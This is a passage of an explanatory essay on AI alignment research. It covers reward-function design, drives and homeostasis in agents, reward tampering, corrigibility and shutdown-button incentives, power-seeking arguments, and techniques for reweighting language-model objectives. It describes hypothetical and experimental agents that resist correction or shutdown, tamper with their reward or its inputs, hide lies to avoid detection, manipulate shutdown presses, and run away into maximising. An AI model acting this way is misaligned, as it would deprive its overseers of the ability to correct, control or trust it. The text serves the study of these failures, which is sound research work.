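Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected strongly in a comment. Natural selection had a single criterion, how many copies of its genes an animal passes on. Rats have no concept of this and instead have a complicated set of drives, one of which makes salt attractive under certain conditions. Yudkowsky argued that the salt drive looks like a simple goal to us only because our own brains work in a similar way. If we think of natural selection as a programmer, the result was bizarre,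 because the rat's drives include no representation of the criterion that shaped them.

Byrnes replied that he and Yudkowsky were making different comparisons. In Yudkowsky's, the programmer acts like evolution, running a training process that shapes the whole system, including its goals. Byrnes agreed that the objection would be right in that case. In his own comparison, the programmer acts like the genome. People write the learning algorithm directly, as they did for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and also write a steering system that guides it as it learns. Evolution took many generations to find the salt rule, but each rat's genome put the rule in place before the rat had learned anything.

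The right comparison depends on how people build the AI. If developers train a large network and hope that suitable goals appear inside it, the salt experiment offers little reassurance. If they write a separate reward system, the experiment shows that a short built-in rule can direct a learned system in a situation that is new to it.

But Byrnes's comparison leaves out where the genome's rule came from, which he addresses in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. Evolution tried out countless reward functions on countless animals. Developers can't do the same, because they would need millions or billions of large training runs, and even one is expensive. They can adjust a few numbers by trial and error, but they have to write the rest of the reward function themselves. The rat is therefore evidence that a good steering system can exist, but not that people know how to write one.

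### Writing the reward function

Much of Byrnes's recent work is about that problem. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that researchers neglect the reward function because it is such a small part of the program. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Yet if a programmer gives a system like AlphaZero +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it will become as good at losing as it would have been at winning.

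He gives lying as an example of how hard it is to choose the reward. A penalty for lying sounds sensible, but in practice it is a penalty for getting caught lying, because a program can punish only the lies it detects. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world "behaviorist", and argues that they will eventually teach a capable AI to cheat whenever it can avoid detection. A larger penalty for lying wouldn't help, because it would also give the AI more reason to hide its lies.

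Byrnes thinks human brains partly avoid this because some of their rewards respond to thoughts. A spider in plain view triggers an innate alarm, and a learned predictor upstream of the reward keeps the alarm going by responding to thoughts about spiders. If the alarm depended only on sight, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. He proposes that compassion works the same way. People learn what another person's suffering is like when others are present, and the predictor then responds when they think about someone suffering. It stops learning when nobody is there, so it doesn't gradually learn that hurting absent people brings no penalty.

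In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, Byrnes considers how to give an AI two rewards of this kind. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone approves of you, and he believes it also leads people to take pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the human pleasures of watching enemies suffer and picking fights with them. Engineers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval the AI cares about.

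The two rewards would need the right balance. If the Sympathy Reward were extremely strong, a powerful AI might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin because they would feel wonderful. If it were extremely weak, sympathy would have no effect. Byrnes infers that some strength in between would make the AI care without overriding everything else, but he doesn't know what that strength is and concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

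Adjustable weights could help engineers look for that balance without retraining the AI. They would still need a way to tell when they had found it, and an AI that wanted their approval might behave well at any setting they tried. Byrnes also worries that an AI could take pride in appearing honest, which is easier to learn than honesty. He hopes that disliking confusion and enjoying understanding might grow into real pride in telling the truth, as he thinks they did in him. He calls the mechanism convoluted and is unsure how part of it works.

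## What would an agent do about its own future needs?

The Michigan rats could not have known that they would soon need salt, but an agent that plans may foresee a change in its needs, and may even be able to cause one. Its choices then depend on how it scores days when its needs will differ from today's.

Suppose an agent needs salt and expects to need it tomorrow too, when it will be able to collect one unit. Tonight it could take a pill that replaces tomorrow's need for salt with a need for sugar. Sugar is plentiful, so it would collect five units. Each unit is worth 1 to an agent that needs it and 0 to one that doesn't. Designers could give the agent any of three scoring rules:

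| Rule | How the agent scores tomorrow | What it expects to collect tomorrow if it takes the pill | Score without the pill | Score with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | By tomorrow's need | 5 sugar | 1 | 5 |
| B | By today's need | 5 sugar | 1 | 0 |
| C | By today's need | 1 salt | 1 | 1 |

Under Rule A, the agent takes the pill and ends up with no salt, which is a poor result if its designers wanted salt. Under Rule B, it refuses the pill, and it would give up anything worth less than a unit of salt to stop someone from hiding the pill in its food. Under Rule C, the agent plans as though today's need will last, so it would give up nothing to take the pill or to avoid it. If somebody gave it the pill, it would collect sugar the next day.

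Rule C also leaves the agent unprepared. Suppose it isn't thirsty tonight but will cross a desert tomorrow. Filling a bottle carries a penalty of 0.1, and the water will be worth 1 once the agent is thirsty. Under Rule A, filling the bottle scores 0.9, so the agent fills it. Under Rule C, filling it scores −0.1, so the agent sets out without water. Under Rule B, water also has no value in itself, but the agent foresees that thirst will make it abandon the salt to look for a well. It fills the bottle if doing so saves more than 0.1 units of salt.

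People use both rules. They pack a lunch straight after breakfast, when they aren't hungry, which fits Rule A. Those who refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted are following Rule B.

People also manipulate their own needs. Millidge notes in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that when people do fight their appetites, they usually interfere with the control loop and leave the objective alone. His examples include a story, possibly apocryphal, that Romans vomited during banquets to make room for more food. An agent rewarded for reducing its drive would gain nothing from this, because it would lose as much reward by vomiting one meal as it earned by eating the next. Vomiting can increase total reward only if the pleasure of eating outweighs the unpleasantness of losing the meal. Bulimia interferes with the same loop for the opposite reason, to quiet hunger.

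### Rocks, diamonds and a reward that can change

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can change the function that computes their reward. In one of its gridworlds, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its makers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares are switches that flip the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between +1 and −1.

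A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes whatever reward it will receive, so it follows Rule A. Its best option is to set both rewards to +1 and collect both.

Everitt and colleagues credit Schmidhuber with a remedy, *current-reward-function optimization*, in which the agent scores every imagined future by the reward function it has now. This makes its behaviour time-inconsistent, because it may drop a plan halfway through when the function changes. An agent that takes this inconsistency into account follows Rule B, so it avoids both the user and the switches and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores it follows Rule C and has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds, as its makers intended.

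To work out what each agent has a reason to influence, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. They make three assumptions:

1. The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. The reward function carries no information about how the world will change.
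3. The reward at each moment depends on the state of the world, and not on which reward function is in place by then.

Under all three, the only reason a Rule B agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. Under the first and third, a Rule C agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all. A standard agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function unless that function already gives every state the maximum reward.

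The first assumption fails more easily for bodily needs than for a computer program. A robot with a low battery moves slowly and delivers fewer parcels, so even under Rule C it has a reason to influence its charge. Everitt and colleagues give a social example in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

Some ordinary algorithms may already resemble one rule or the other. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, judged by the agent's current values, so it learns as though it will always choose by those values. Earlier analyses suggest that this makes it resemble Rule C. Some variants of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may resemble Rule B. Everitt and colleagues don't think one rule is always better, because a Rule B agent protects its reward function from accidents, while a Rule C agent lets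 its makers change it.

They also recognise the problem of the empty bottle, since a Rule C agent can't prepare for a change it ignores. One alternative is an agent that tries to satisfy a fixed reward function it doesn't fully know, and treats its makers' corrections as evidence about that function. In the gridworld, this agent goes to the user first to find out what to collect. It can also prepare for several possible answers. But it might interrogate the user by force to get the information, and it will ignore a correction that it wrongly judges to be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns from corrections but applies Rule C to any change in the learning process itself.

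For an agent with a body, designers may need only a simpler division, treating thirst as a fact about the world that feeds into a fixed rule for what water is worth. The agent would then plan for thirst as Rule A does and fill its bottle. If it applied Rule C to the rule for valuing water, it would not resist when the designers changed how much thirst should matter.

This agent might still take the pill if the pill changed the bodily signal but not the rule. Everitt and colleagues treat such cases separately, as tampering with the input to the reward function. In another of their gridworlds, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows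 what the agent's internal codes mean. There is also no distinction between tampering and other changes in the mathematics of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so designers have to decide that drinking is a proper way to end thirst and that resetting the gauge is not.

### Paying an agent not to care

Instead of changing how an agent plans, designers could adjust what it earns. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose makers keep someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, in case it turns against them. A capable AI would try to seize the detonator first. Armstrong's idea is to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off:

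v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here ω is one way the world could turn out if the event happens, and u(ω) is its original value to the AI. U(E₁) is the average value the AI expects if the event happens, and U(E₀) is the average it expects if the event doesn't. The new value, v, therefore has the same average in both cases.

The event can be taking the pill. An agent with Rule A expects 5 with the pill and 1 without, so its adjustment is −5 + 1 = −4, and the pill scores 5 − 4 = 1. An agent with Rule B expects 0 with the pill and 1 without, so its adjustment is +1, and the pill also scores 1. With these adjustments, neither agent has a reason to take or resist the pill.

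Armstrong recommends using an event whose probability stays fixed, such as a quantum measurement. If the AI discovered that one outcome was impossible, the adjustment would require dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also warns that an AI that rewrites itself might not keep the adjustment.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied a version of this idea to a shutdown button. An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

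A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If it is too low, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A penalty for dying kept the Crafter agent out of the lava, but a penalty for being off would give an agent a reason to resist shutdown.

Soares and colleagues therefore calculate the payment separately for each action a that the agent might take beforehand:

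f(a) = E[normal goal | no press, a] − E[shutdown goal | press, a]

The first term is the value the agent expects under its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and the second is the value it expects under the shutdown goal if somebody does. They proved that, in a model with one action before the press and one after, this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

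They also proved that, until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it believed nobody ever would. So it has the same weakness as the agent that crosses the desert without water. Their example is an AI that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command would take a little extra time, and the agent won't spend that time, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown.

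Their agent also has an incentive that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Without interfering, the agent expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent's score is an average over only the cases where the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, those are all heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm.

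Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve this. Under Rule C, which is one such way, the agent imagines the tails case with its goal intact and scores it as 0, so it expects 5 either way and has no reason to build the arm. But the agent still has no reason to make the machines obey the button.

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to a button that disables such requests. The agent takes the detour if its makers forbid it to refuse requests, and loops back to trigger more requests if they reward it for accepting them.

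Hudson first gives the agent a free way to refuse any request, so that it has no reason to pay for a detour. The agent then receives, for each action, the reward it would expect if it refused requests, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. It chooses each action for that immediate reward alone. Suppose an uninterrupted direct trip is worth 10, the detour reduces that to 9, and half of all direct trips bring a request. With a bonus of 0.5, the values are:

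| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after Hudson's change |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.5 |
| Disable requests first, refuse any | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first, accept any | 9 | 9.5 |

The best action is now to go directly and accept requests. Hudson proved that the method makes nearly any goal corrigible, with no loss of performance before the first request. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't value keeping its goal for its own sake, and that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. Disrupting the channel for requests must also lower the agent's reward at least slightly. If thirst arrived as an update to its goal, this agent would probably also cross the desert without water, because its reward is calculated as though updates never take effect.

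Researchers still disagree about what shutdown behavior to require of agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires agents to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances. It also drops the requirement that they never cause a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage one.

### Is enough enough?

Hunger ends when an animal has eaten enough. Millidge argues that goals that can be satisfied in this way are likely to be safer than goals an agent can always pursue further, especially if many situations count as good enough. An agent that can easily reach its goal has less reason to gather power to do so.

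Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, develops the argument. Each of the agent's objectives has a target, and the agent loses points by the square of its distance from each one:

score = −w₁(x₁ − t₁)² − w₂(x₂ − t₂)² − …

Here x is the current level, t is the target and w is the importance of the objective. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips makes about 100 and then stops. Large misses are penalized far more than small ones, so the agent doesn't pursue one objective while neglecting the rest. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction, because it assumes that its targets may change and so has little reason to plan far ahead.

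Whether the agent lets anyone change its target depends on that assumption more than on the target itself. Suppose the agent has its 100 paperclips, and its makers want to raise the target to 200. Under Rule B, the agent foresees that it will make another 100 and scores the result by today's target, which gives −100² = −10,000 if w is 1. The score can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit, so the agent has a strong reason to stop them. Under Rule C, an agent with the same target would not resist.

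Pihlakas lists changing targets among the open problems. Some needs return every day, so an agent that has enough for today can still have a reason to secure a supply for every future day. An impossible target could take up all of an agent's effort, because it would always be the furthest from being met.

Learning to stop can also be difficult in practice. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested common learning algorithms in five-by-five grid rooms. When food was always good to eat, DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, scored about 19.9, the same as a short set of handwritten rules. When the agents also lost points for eating too little or too much, the handwritten rules scored +8.2, while DQN scored about −91 and two other algorithms about −92. A random agent scored −90.75.

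The agents could sense their own food level and had trained for about a million steps. In a version where the room's layout never changed, the best DQN agent improved only to −73. These totals don't show whether the agents starved or overate. Other learners, including the four-legged robots that kept two nutrients steady, have managed similar tasks, so the failure may be due to these algorithms or the amount of training. Pihlakas plans to test whether agents let others change their objectives, but these benchmarks don't include such a test.

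An agent may also find an easier way to satisfy its needs. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a puzzle in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had needs to explore, grasp things and open doors, and earned reward for reducing them. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Without this action, 71 of 80 agents learned the puzzle, but with it only 2 of 80 did, and the rest kept acting almost at random. In a second puzzle, all 20 agents learned without the action and none of 20 learned with it.

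The reward did not cause the failure. All three needs started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. An agent can't earn more than that by relieving its needs, however often it presses the reset, because any further relief only cancels the growth of the needs since the last press. Solving the puzzle earned up to 1 point more. In each of 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and solving the puzzle.

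The best plan was to take the relief and then do the work, but the learning algorithm didn't find it. A cap on the reward limits what an agent can gain by tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything else. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, every agent solved the task again, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did. The evidence comes from one algorithm and two small puzzles.

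*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers deliberately satisfy an AI's unintended wants when doing so takes few resources. It argues that such wants aren't dangerous in themselves, but become dangerous if the AI's best way to fulfil them is to get around its developers' control. If Metoyer's result carries over to larger systems, developers would have to be careful about supplying what the AI wants for free.

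Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected to Millidge's argument in a comment on the essay. A formal *satisficer* picks at random among all the options that are good enough, and Turner had shown that such agents still tend to seek power.

For example, suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off or stay on and go to one of three rooms. Suppose also that exactly two of these four outcomes are good enough, and the robot picks one of those two at random. "Off" is in three of the six possible pairs, and the robot picks it half the time in those cases. Averaged over all six pairs, the robot stays on three times in four. A robot that always picks its one favourite outcome also stays on for three of its four possible favourites. Accepting "good enough" makes no difference here because staying on still leaves more outcomes open.

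In a 2022 conference paper, Turner and Tadepalli extended such results to many kinds of decision-making. They identify the relevant property as retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's objective can turn it towards different outcomes. Engineers want the same property when they try to redirect an agent by changing its need weights. An agent that responds well to new weights may therefore have a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open under most of the weights it could receive.

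The result is an average over many possible goals, so it doesn't show that any particular agent will seek power. Turner added that he doesn't think these arguments apply to what people call satisficing in the real world. A person who has eaten enough stops eating and perhaps rests, rather than picking at random from every plan that would keep them fed. Pihlakas's agent is supposed to rest in the same way, but its scoring formula doesn't favour rest. When it has exactly 100 paperclips, it scores the same for sitting still as for building a fence around them. Designers would have to penalise effort or make rest the default, and even then the agent might build the fence if it expected someone to take a paperclip.

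## Can a language model's objectives be reweighted while it runs?

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of one. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through preference training. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score new responses, and developers adjust the language model until its responses score higher. Often one reward model scores helpfulness and another harmlessness, and developers add the scores using fixed weights. Most research on training for several objectives reduces them to one number in a similar way, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026).

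The finished model's policy fits only the weighting of objectives used in training. Like a cached value, the policy keeps the result but not the objective weights that produced it, so developers who later want more caution or shorter answers have to train again. They could train a separate model for each weighting, but *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) reports that this took five training runs and 160,000 sampled responses for only five weightings of two objectives. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the objective weights adjustable after training.

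### Telling the model the weights

The easiest way to reweight a model's objectives while it runs is to ask it to. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested this by asking models to change qualities of a text, such as its reading difficulty and formality. Every model, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3-70B, had severe side effects, changing qualities it should have left alone. Giving the target on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly.

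Developers can instead train the model to follow such numbers. In 2024, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, did this in three stages:

1. Reward models score every response in a dataset. The developers write the scores into the prompt and train the model to produce the response that earned them, so it learns what a response with helpfulness 1.2 and harmlessness −0.5 looks like.
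2. Few responses in the dataset score high on everything. The model therefore writes new ones for ambitious target scores, and the developers keep the best for further training.
3. A user picks weights, and a formula turns them into target scores for the prompt.

With two objectives, one version of the formula sets the target to the top score for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 and to a proportionally lower score for the other objective. Suppose scores run from −2 to +2 and the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The target scores in the prompt are 2 for helpfulness and 2 × 0.2 × 4 − 2 = −0.4 for harmlessness. The method reached better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than training a separate model for each weighting, with about 10% of the computing time.

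Conditional language policies take the objective weights as input and are trained on a reward that uses the same weights. Some versions put the weights in the prompt. Others feed them into the network's attention layers, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). These policies are the language-model versions of value functions that take needs as an input, and they likewise depend on the weightings used in training.

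The prompt version responded weakly to changes in the weight on helpfulness. Karouzos and Aletras trained one on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, and raised the weight from 0 to 1 in ten steps. The average helpfulness score varied by only 0.300, around about 5.4, and it fell in three of the ten steps.

### Averaging separately trained models

*Rewarded soups* (2023) needs one training run per objective, however many weightings people want. Developers start from one model, train a copy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and average the copies' parameters:

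θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the full lists of parameters of the two copies. A new weighting requires only a new average.

Averaging networks' parameters is different from averaging their behaviour, because a network multiplies its parameters together. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. If one copy has a = 1 and b = 3, and another has a = 3 and b = 1, both triple their input. Their average has a = 2 and b = 2, so the averaged network quadruples its input. This problem is smaller for copies that stay near their common starting point. But *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best policy for a given weighting may not be among the averages.

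*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that averaged models did worse the more often the training data preferred one response for its helpfulness and the other for its harmlessness. When 90% of the comparisons conflicted, the averaged models were hardly better than the model before preference training. Reducing the conflicts improved the scores but generally narrowed the range of scores that changing the weights could produce.

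Weights outside the trained range are harder still. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) studied a generator of test scenarios rather than a language model, training one copy for realism and another for adversarial difficulty. Averaging the two copies with weights between 0 and 1 gave sensible mixtures, but the averaged model quickly became unstable outside that range, for example at 1.5 and −0.5. Adding multiples of the parameter changes from each kind of training was much more stable.

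Negative coefficients can help when each copy of the model was trained on a mixture of rewards. *Bone Soups* (2025) trains copies this way, then solves for the combination that matches the user's weights. If the copies were trained with reward weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), a user who wants (0.9, 0.1) gets 1.5 times the first copy minus 0.5 times the second. Both of the resulting reward weights are still positive, so neither objective is reversed.

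Karouzos and Aletras improved on averaging by training the parts together. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original parameters W₀ alone and adds a small set of new ones, an adapter, for each objective:

W = W₀ + λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the adapters' contributions, up to a constant scale factor, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights. During training, the same weights set both the mixture of adapters that generates a response and the reward used to score it, so each mixture learns to maximize the reward with its own weights. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only the mixture, or only the reward, the range of helpfulness scores on Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 0.14.

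When both varied, helpfulness scores spanned 1.931 and harmlessness scores 1.982, more than five times the ranges with the prompt version. At weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, LambdaMix beat every rival's best score on both objectives. LambdaMix required one training run and 32,000 responses. On another model, Olmo 3 7B, a system that switches among separately trained adapters offered a better set of trade-offs than LambdaMix.

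These adapters resemble a set of stored policies, but the mixing happens inside the network, so the guarantees for adding up values don't apply. As with the robot that carried loose boxes, the weights are never negative, so an engineer can't reverse an objective.

### Mixing predictions at each token

Developers can also run the separately trained models side by side. In Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, each model gives every possible next token a probability. For each token, the program raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product.

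Suppose the next word can only be "Sure" or "Sorry". A model trained for helpfulness gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and one trained for harmlessness gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.490 and √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.374. Dividing by their sum, 0.864, gives about 0.57 and 0.43. Other weights give these mixtures:

| Weight on helpfulness model | Weight on harmlessness model | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
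|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The reason for multiplying lies in how the models learned. Preference training usually rewards high scores but penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model π_ref. Under that trade-off, the best policy for reward Rᵢ gives a whole response y a probability proportional to:

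πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If the weights add up to 1, the product of two such policies, each raised to its weight, is proportional to:

π_ref(y) × exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y))/β)

Multiplying the models' policies gives the best policy for the weighted sum of their rewards. The program never needs the rewards, because the models' probabilities already reflect them. Of the methods for language models, this one is the most similar to reward bases. Unlike Todorov's rule, it suits an agent that wants some of each outcome.

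The mathematics applies to mixing whole responses, but the program mixes one token at a time, which can lead to a worse choice. In the two-door problem, let the first token be the door and the second the portion behind it, with the same default choices and penalty as in the calculation with Todorov's method. The salt and sugar policies each choose door A 78% of the time, because the largest single portions of salt and of sugar are both there. Their mixture also chooses door A 78% of the time, and a program that always takes the most likely token always goes there. Mixing whole responses would favour door B, which has the mixed portion. Shi and colleagues expect little loss from working token by token, and their results suggest that this is often true, but it depends on the early tokens not ruling out the best compromise.

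One test used three copies of Llama 2 7B, trained respectively for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, the method earned 12.8% more total reward than averaging the models' parameters. It can also combine models of different sizes if they use the same tokens. However, every model has to run for every token, which takes more memory. The method also did worse than a model trained specifically for a balance of harmlessness and humour.

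Shi and colleagues also had some success with negative weights, in cases where averaging parameters failed. The bottom row of the table shows how a negative weight could reverse an objective, as the rats' need for salt did. But a negative weight means dividing by a probability, which can favour nonsense. With weights of 2 and −1, a word that the models give probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 scores 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1, while a word that both give 0.5 scores 0.5.

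Value-guided decoding needs only one language model. The model proposes several continuations, value functions estimate how well each would serve each objective, and the program continues with the one that has the highest weighted total of these estimates. The method can choose only among the continuations that the model proposes.

The method in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) computes the weights itself. For each block of text, it finds the weights that make the candidates score lowest, then chooses the candidate that scores best under them. This protects the objective that is doing worst. The method took less than 4.5% longer than similar methods with fixed weights. With up to ten objectives, it did better than equal weighting every time, although both did worse as the number of objectives grew. Karouzos and Aletras describe another change from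 2025, which replaces the separate reward models for each objective with a single model that takes the weights as input.

### Adding a direction to the activations

As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often run a model on examples that show a trait and examples that don't, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes this as the predominant approach. The difference is a direction, v, which they add while the model runs, as in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026):

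h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Activation steering, like the additive κ model of the salt rats, leaves everything learned unchanged, but someone has to supply the right direction and a suitable strength.

Strong steering can push a model's activations outside their normal range. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared steering directions built from different selections of examples. As the strength rose from 2 to 8, one direction raised the share of outputs with the target behaviour from 0% to 86%, but 15% of the outputs became degenerate. Another direction reached 52%, with 48% degenerate. A direction built from a random draw of examples reached 98% with no degenerate outputs, so the results depend a good deal on which examples are used.

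Steering several traits at once causes interference. If the direction for warmth is (1, 0) and the direction for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8), a push along the second also adds 0.6 of warmth. Engineers can remove this overlap by pushing along (0, 0.8) instead. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) does this, and also limits the range and adjusts the amount of steering. It reports that some interference remains and that warmth and sycophancy are especially hard to separate, probably because some examples for one trait also show the other.

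Plain prompting has side effects, but it is a strong alternative to other methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google. When these were weighted about equally, the other methods almost never produced both a stronger effect and less damage than a prompt. The result was less robust when only a few side effects mattered.

### Who sets the weights?

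In all these methods, a person or a program outside the model chooses the weights. The weight the rats put on salt changed because their blood had changed. A language model has no comparable internal condition that runs down as the model works and makes some outcomes more valuable. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) similarly argues that most AI systems don't keep a lasting model of their own internal state.

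According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), such a state would require variables with safe ranges, like energy supply, temperature or accumulated cost, that change with the agent's actions and affect both its reward and its policy. A budget of computing time could be one of these variables for a language model, but only if a low budget changed the model's objectives as well as how long it could run.

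Letting users reweight a model's objectives also raises a safety concern. Karouzos and Aletras warn that a user could lower the weight on harmlessness, and they advise developers to test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. Animals are partly protected from such tampering because others can't easily change their bodily needs.

Some experiments describe an imaginary body to the model in words. The agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) have simulated levels of cortisol and endorphin. When a level passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it feels guilty or satisfied. The model receives this as more text, and its response depends on what it has learned about people who say they feel guilty.

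### Keeping two levels steady

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a variable in a simulated body near its target when they receive its level as text. At each step, the model read the level, decided how many potatoes to eat, and received a reward that fell when the level strayed too far above or below the target. The level also changed at random. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played runs of 100 steps.

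Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, each with a target of 100 and its own unlimited supply, they often began well and then failed. The right rule was to eat exactly the shortfall, or nothing if there was none. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then ate more of the second resource at almost every step and ended 227 units above the target. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at a time, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and ended 10,978 units above the target.

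Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tested a task in which models could divide ten units between two goals at each step. Each additional unit of the same goal earned a smaller reward. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with balanced choices, then put everything into the first goal and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint in the instructions that balance earns more reward reduced such failures but did not end them.

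Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta give no figure for the share of runs that slid into maximising. They explain in a post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averages would hide when each run failed and which objective took over. The numbering of the example logs, which include only runs with failures, suggests that at least nine of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two targets contained some fault. These faults range from needless repetition to runaway eating, so the share of runaway cases could be much lower. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025), a plan for further work, lists the failure rate and the step at which failures begin among the things to measure. Both models date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so the experiment is better evidence of a kind of failure to test for than of how often it happens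 today.

Loss of information doesn't explain the failures, since the instructions were still available and the models needed only the current levels to choose correctly. One explanation is that the models continued the pattern of their recent actions. Another is that preference training usually adds objectives linearly, which often makes it best to pursue one and neglect the rest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Pihlakas proposes shortening the record of past actions, repeating the instructions, or returning the model to an earlier point when runaway behavior starts. If the models are copying their past actions, a model that sees only the current levels should do better.

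Engineers can also move regulation outside the model. *Gubernaut* (2026) puts a homeostatic controller in ordinary code around a language model, on the grounds that a second language model acting as supervisor could have the same faults as the first. The controller chooses an instruction for the next reply and limits the model's temperature, which determines how randomly it chooses tokens. This resembles the division of labour between the hypothalamus and the cortex, but the controller still depends on the model to follow its instruction.

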